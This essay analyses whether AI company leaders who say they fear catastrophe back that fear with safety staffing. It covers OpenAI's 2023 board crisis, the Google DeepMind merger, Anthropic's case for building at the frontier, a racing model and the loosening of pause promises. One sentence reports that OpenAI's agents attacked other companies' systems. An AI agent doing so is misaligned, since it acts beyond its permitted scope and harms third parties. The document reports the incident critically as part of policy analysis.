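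The board soon chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shear had put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 5% and 50% and had argued that the industry should slow down a lot. A year of OpenAI under Shear would have been a good test of how a leader worried about AI risk runs a company he didn't build. But most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned too soon for Shear to have hired any safety researchers.

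Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats in the settlement. D'Angelo stayed, and two newcomers joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman regained his seat the following March. He also gained informal leverage over the board, since every future director would know that the staff had once been ready to leave with him.

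OpenAI continued its safety work at first. In December 2023 it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework and announced $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling superhuman AI. The next spring, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned and the company dissolved their team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about 30 people there had once worked on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by August 2024.

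People disagree about whether the crisis was about safety. Shear said the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board found a breakdown in trust and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. Toner later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If she is right, safety was at least part of the dispute, so the change in the board wasn't independent of what happened to safety staff afterwards.

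The data are also too limited for a proper difference-in-differences analysis. The fall from 30 to 16 is one former employee's estimate, and nobody published comparable figures for other companies over the same months. The AI Safety Index can't supply them because its first edition appeared more than a year after the crisis.

Using Anthropic as the comparison company would create another problem, because people moved there from OpenAI. Suppose five of the 14 people who left OpenAI's safety work joined Anthropic's, and that this alone took Anthropic's team from 30 to 35. Difference-in-differences would then give an effect of −19 (OpenAI's −14 minus Anthropic's +5), even though OpenAI lost only 14 people and the two companies together lost only nine.

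Some of the trouble also began before the crisis. Leike's team was already competing with ChatGPT for scarce chips by then, and when he resigned he wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". The crisis probably weakened the team further.

Altman's stated belief about the risk does not explain the losses well. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and there is no sign that he became less worried between November 2023 and May 2024. Yet by Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell by almost half. A team can shrink that fast when its defenders lose power, even if the chief executive hasn't changed his mind about the danger.

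### Google puts Hassabis in charge of Brain

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, into Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind, led the combined lab. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's research division, including Brain, became the company's chief scientist.

Google did this to catch up with OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT five months earlier. Sundar Pichai said combining the two groups would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". As at Meta, the motive was commercial, which makes the case more useful because Pichai apparently didn't choose Hassabis for his views on extinction. Those views were already well known, though, and Dean had said much less about extinction.

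When Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, only Brain's researchers got a new leader. DeepMind's safety researchers had already worked under Hassabis for years, so their team's growth after the merger is not evidence of what happens when a leader who is more worried about catastrophic risk takes over. To measure that, we would need to know how many Brain staff worked on technical safety before and after the merger, but Google has never published those numbers.

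In August 2024 Rohin Shah and his colleagues at DeepMind wrote that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team had therefore almost doubled in about 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9). If it had 30 people at the end, it started with about 16.

The merger may have contributed to this growth by giving Hassabis more staff and computing power to distribute, or by bringing Brain researchers into Shah's team. But the 2023 figure includes the months before the merger, and the published percentages don't separate new recruits from transfers. Worry about AI was also spreading through the industry. About a month after the merger, Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. If safety teams elsewhere also nearly doubled over those 20 months, the difference-in-differences would be close to zero.

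The merger also changed the boundaries of the organisation, which can distort any count. Suppose DeepMind and Brain each had 1,500 staff, with 20 working on technical safety at DeepMind and four at Brain. The safety share would fall from 1.3% at DeepMind before the merger to 0.8% at the combined laboratory after it, although nobody had changed jobs. To avoid this, a researcher would have to count the staff of both laboratories in both periods.

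In April 2024, a year after the previous reorganization, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. Depending on who counts as safety staff, the transfer could increase Google DeepMind's safety headcount without increasing Google's.

Hassabis's job changed too. DeepMind had mostly done research, but Google DeepMind had to build Gemini and get it into Google's products quickly. He had more people to assign to safety, but he also came under more pressure to compete commercially, and the two effects could easily have cancelled out. Google could answer much of the question from its personnel records by applying one definition of safety work to everyone at Brain and DeepMind in early 2023 and to the same people a year later.

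## Why leaders who fear the technology still build it

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all say that AI could cause a catastrophe, and all of them build it. If their reasons for building it are sound, a leader who fears AI may still put most of his staff on making it more powerful. Having a small share of staff on safety then wouldn't show that his fear is fake, though it might if his reasons are excuses.

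Anthropic has given the fullest explanation. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its models should behave, calls building a technology the company considers so dangerous "a calculated bet". The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. The bet depends on four claims: that powerful AI will arrive with or without Anthropic, that the world is safer if careful developers lead, that safety research needs the most advanced models, and that a leading company can change how the others behave.

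### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) bases the forecast on computing power. The amount used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, models had improved predictably as that amount grew, and training one still cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope. The company would have preferred a slower transition but felt it had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". By January 2026 Amodei was calling the transition "inevitable".

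The people who forecast that the technology was coming anyway also helped bring it about. Members of Anthropic's founding team worked out in 2019 how predictably models improve with size, and the team then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Their work made the technology come sooner, so the forecast is a weaker excuse for building it.

Anthropic can reply that the past doesn't settle what it should do now. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would probably build the same systems soon afterwards. This argument is good in 2026 but was weaker in 2021, when far fewer companies were training such models and Anthropic's founders could still affect whether there would be a race.

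Governments might also stop all AI developers at once. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Lifland disagrees. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as he could without losing.

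The practical difficulty with a pause is checking that everyone has stopped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead. But it also cites nuclear arms treaties as evidence that countries can build such checks, given time, which makes a pause difficult but feasible. In June the company also thought that having the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. This seems inconsistent with Amodei calling a pause "undesirable" in November, unless he only meant an immediate one.

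### Should careful developers lead?

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's training delay used hypothetical numbers to argue for staying in the race. If things had an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic developing AI quickly, but only 60% with anyone else doing so, Amodei could be very frightened and still think that stopping alone would be a bad bet.

This leaves out Anthropic's effect on other companies. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of finishing first, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it does and 60% if another company does. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%, against 60% without Anthropic. But if competition from Anthropic makes every company hurry, and this takes ten points off both figures, the overall chance falls to 58% and the world would be better off without Anthropic. Its existence improves the odds only if the loss is less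 than eight points, and nobody knows whether it is.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published in late November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) accuses the company of speeding up the AI race by advancing the frontier itself, helping Chinese developers who trained their models on its models' outputs, and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. Zarkesh also blames Anthropic's hawkish attitude to its rivals and China for hampering cooperation.

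The letter is an insider's judgement rather than a measurement, and OpenAI and Google had many reasons of their own to hurry. Anthropic didn't start the chatbot race either. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Four years later, though, Anthropic was in front, which makes it harder to argue that the company isn't speeding up the race.

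The 80% and 60% also come from people comparing themselves with their competitors. Zarkesh sees an "institutional incentive to maintain a pessimistic view of its competitors' intentions", because Anthropic's reason for racing gets weaker as its rivals get more careful. If the competitors' figure were 75%, Anthropic's presence would add only two points in the example above, and speeding up the race even very slightly would cancel that gain.

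Anthropic's distrust has some basis, since xAI has hardly any visible safety team and OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems. But Amodei says similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Does safety research need the strongest models?

In 2023, Anthropic said that a major reason it exists is to do safety research on large models. It argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods, such as having models debate each other while a person judges, work only with large models. Researchers also need to see how methods hold up as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require access to them. The company admitted that safety-motivated research might speed up dangerous technology, and called the trade-off a balancing act.

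These reasons support having access to a frontier model, but not being the first to build one. A company a few months behind could do nearly all the same research. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then adopted a policy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Outside evaluators can also study a company's most advanced models without building any, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic.

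Amodei has since weakened the 2023 case himself. He said a pause made little sense that year because studying the models of the time was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If so, safety researchers wouldn't have missed much by working with slightly older models. Anthropic could reply that it needed those years to build a team and methods before the informative models arrived. Amodei calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight, so the claim that safety research needs the newest models is stronger now than when the company first relied on it.

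### Can a leading company change the others?

Amodei calls his plan for influencing the industry the "Race to the Top". Anthropic would show that responsible practices are possible, and other companies would copy them to compete for staff, customers and reputation. He says the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that leaders who fear AI can influence other companies by building it. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A research institute with no products might have written an equally good policy, but rivals would have felt less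 pressure to match it.

In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak objected that the statement didn't discuss why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, or how its founders, funders and employees would resist the enormous incentives to accelerate. The spread of safety frameworks partly answers the question about other laboratories, but the question about incentives is still open.

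Competitors can also copy a company's racing. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces others to race both to superintelligence and to the "top", and that this is a bad deal if the top is still woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, though he writes that it also lets a company pull others upward with more force. He adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind, so a leader who wanted influence but feared acceleration could choose to come second.

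### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

Altman made a version of this argument in a 2015 email to Musk, saying that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should build it first. In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, he added that if companies build advanced AI early, while computing power is scarce, it should improve gradually and society can adapt to each step. If they wait until chips are plentiful, one discovery could cause a sudden leap. That would give even a frightened leader a reason to hurry. But it doesn't fit well with OpenAI's efforts to get as many chips as possible, which make a sudden leap more likely.

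The belief that general AI was coming anyway can explain why Hassabis keeps building it, but not why he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, when hardly anyone else was trying. By early 2026, Hassabis and Amodei were both suggesting that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but he didn't think that was realistic, so he would build it himself and try to make it good.

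OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google, Anthropic in response to OpenAI, and xAI in response to both, which left four companies racing instead of one. Each time, the founders thought that another developer with the right values would make the world safer, but they can't all have been right that they were the careful ones.

### Racing among people who fear disaster

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in a 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

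Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose everybody knows how capable everybody else is, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leading team chooses safety s and wins, the runner-up can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the runner-up must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also about what it can then expect to gain. It will hold back only if

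s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leading team therefore can't be safer than Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to gamble. The table gives the leading team's highest safety level under this limit in four cases.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Safety (Δ/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

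The teams in all four rows fear disaster equally and know exactly how likely it is. Yet the chance of disaster ranges from 0% to 80%, depending on how close the race is and how much the teams dislike each other. If real companies behave like this, a leader's fear could be sincere and still be a poor predictor of how much safety work he does.

In this model, a new company founded by worried people can make things worse. If OpenAI led Google by 0.4 and a newcomer arrived 0.1 behind OpenAI, with enmity at 0.5 throughout, OpenAI's safety would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Distrust of rivals justifies joining the race, but it also makes the race more dangerous by raising enmity.

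Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. A runner-up that knows it is close has more reason to take risks. But real companies, unlike the teams in the model, can make agreements, and they could hardly agree on a pace of development without knowing how fast the others were going. So the finding counts less than it seems to against OpenAI's recent decision to publish a closely guarded measure of how well its models predict text, which Zarkesh praises as a "true olive branch".

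The model also assumes only one winner, whereas several companies have sold similar AI systems side by side for years, and it leaves out safety work that makes a product better instead of slowing it down. Even so, many AI company employees describe their situation in much the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the staff who petitioned in July for a way to slow AI down acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from doing it alone.

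### What growth does to a safety team

A company at the frontier has to pay for computing power, so it needs products, customers and staff to support both. Suppose a company grows over several years from 300 employees, 40 of whom work on safety, to 5,000 employees, 200 of whom work on safety. The safety team is now five times as large, but its share of the company has fallen from 13% to 4%.

The fivefold growth in safety staff is consistent with a leader who is as worried as ever and believes the case for building frontier models. He would say that he needed the other 4,800 employees to pay for the models his 200 safety staff study, and that a company of 300 could never have employed that many safety staff. But the fall in their share of the workforce to 4% could mean that his worry has faded, or that he still worries but keeps giving way to competition.

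Whether a safety team's size or its share of the company's researchers matters more depends partly on the problem. If making AI safe means solving a fixed list of problems, 200 people should get through it faster than 40, whatever the rest of the company does. But if every advance in capability creates new problems, safety work has to keep up with capabilities research, and a falling share of researchers is worrying.

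The case for building at the frontier also sets no minimum for the share of staff who work on safety. A leader can say that a fall from 13% to 4% was necessary to stay in the race, and could say the same about a fall to 1%. A shortage of candidates might be a fair excuse, because keeping the share at 13% would have taken about 670 safety staff, more than the roughly 620 people in the whole field in September 2025. An insider could check whether the company left funded safety posts empty because it couldn't find anyone good enough. If so, the leader was probably trying. If safety managers asked for posts and the leader gave the money to other teams, the share is better evidence of the leader's priorities.

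### How the promises to pause changed

A promise to stop at a danger point would limit how far a leader could use the argument for staying in the race. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if a model was about to become dangerously capable before adequate safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the exception originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger point without equivalent safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company dropped the promise altogether.

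Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the rest went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned several stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

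Williams and Freund add another of Anthropic's reasons, which is that if declaring a model dangerous meant an expensive pause under the old policy, staff had a motive to find that it wasn't. This is a real problem, though a company could also have solved it by letting outsiders decide. The revision also raised the threshold at which Anthropic must make a detailed safety argument, from a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher there to one that could compress two years of past AI progress into one year. Four months later, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it added to its systems.

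Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, but concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to maintain a promise one won't follow. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still think it could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. A staffing promise wouldn't oblige the company to stop while others raced ahead, so competition is a poor excuse for not making one.

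Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta also loosened their commitments, so by the summer of 2026 the industry had fewer promises to stop alone. Conditional offers to stop together replaced them. Anthropic, which made its offer in June, thought a pause by one company would do little except change who was ahead. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* notes that the offer came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares, which made sceptics suspect a business strategy.

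In July Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", and OpenAI said it had helped with the wording of the employees' petition. In his September essay, Amodei changed the request from a pause to a slower pace. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thinks even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in America alone couldn't be enough.

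These moves are consistent with the racing model, in which a company that is much more cautious than its lead allows will fall behind, but everyone would gain from an agreement. They are also consistent with leaders preferring promises that require nothing of them until somebody else acts.

### Telling reasons from excuses

A sincere leader and one who is rationalising can make the same argument word for word. They are likely to behave differently from each other when its premises change, or when acting on it would require a large sacrifice.

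A sincere leader should be able to say in advance what would make him stop. Anthropic has partly done this. In 2023 it wrote that if safety turned out to be unsolvable, its role would be to sound the alarm and help prevent dangerous AI, and Amodei still says that "we would stop" if he came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But he hasn't said what evidence would convince him, and the company has warned that the worst case could look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic's old pause commitment came closest to specifying this, but the company withdrew it before having to act on it.

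Leaders also invite suspicion when their reasons change but their conclusion doesn't. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn from, and in 2026 because authoritarian states might win. Both reasons may be correct, but both support continued building, and each stage of the strategy Zarkesh describes allowed more building than the one before. The main exception is the call for a slower pace. Amodei changed his conclusion when AI began to speed up its own development, which is how a sincere person should respond to alarming news.

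A leader who sincerely wants to stay ahead because rivals are careless should want it less as those rivals become more careful. By the autumn of 2026, Altman and Musk had backed a slowdown, and OpenAI had shelved a model and published its figures. Zarkesh says Anthropic's competitors had come to share many of its concerns, but doubts that the company can bring itself to trust them. A clear test of Anthropic's sincerity would be whether it accepted a verifiable agreement that ended its lead, but nobody has offered it one.

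On this argument, a lead is also worth having only because it lets the leader be more cautious. Anthropic has so far used weeks of its lead this way without giving up first place. It delayed its next training run by six weeks and moved researchers to safety work, and Zarkesh gives it "a great deal of credit" for that. But Zarkesh also remembers how high the bar was for any decision that might make the company fall behind.

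In its 2018 charter, Altman's OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project with good values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In late 2026 Anthropic was ahead, and some forecasters expected AI to match the best researchers in 2027, but OpenAI kept competing. It could argue that Anthropic doesn't have the right values or isn't close enough to AGI, but as a competitor it has an interest in reaching either conclusion.

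If Hassabis believes that no company can slow down without regulators, he should want Google to support strong rules. Google has mostly fought them, though he doesn't set its policy and may have argued for them and lost. Musk does control his company's policy. In 2023 he said he would pause if a pause were realistic, and in 2026 he praised a slowdown but was wary of the joint oversight that could make one work. That wariness is reasonable, but someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown would be expected to propose another way to enforce it. Musk suggested a week or two of testing by rivals, which would add little delay.
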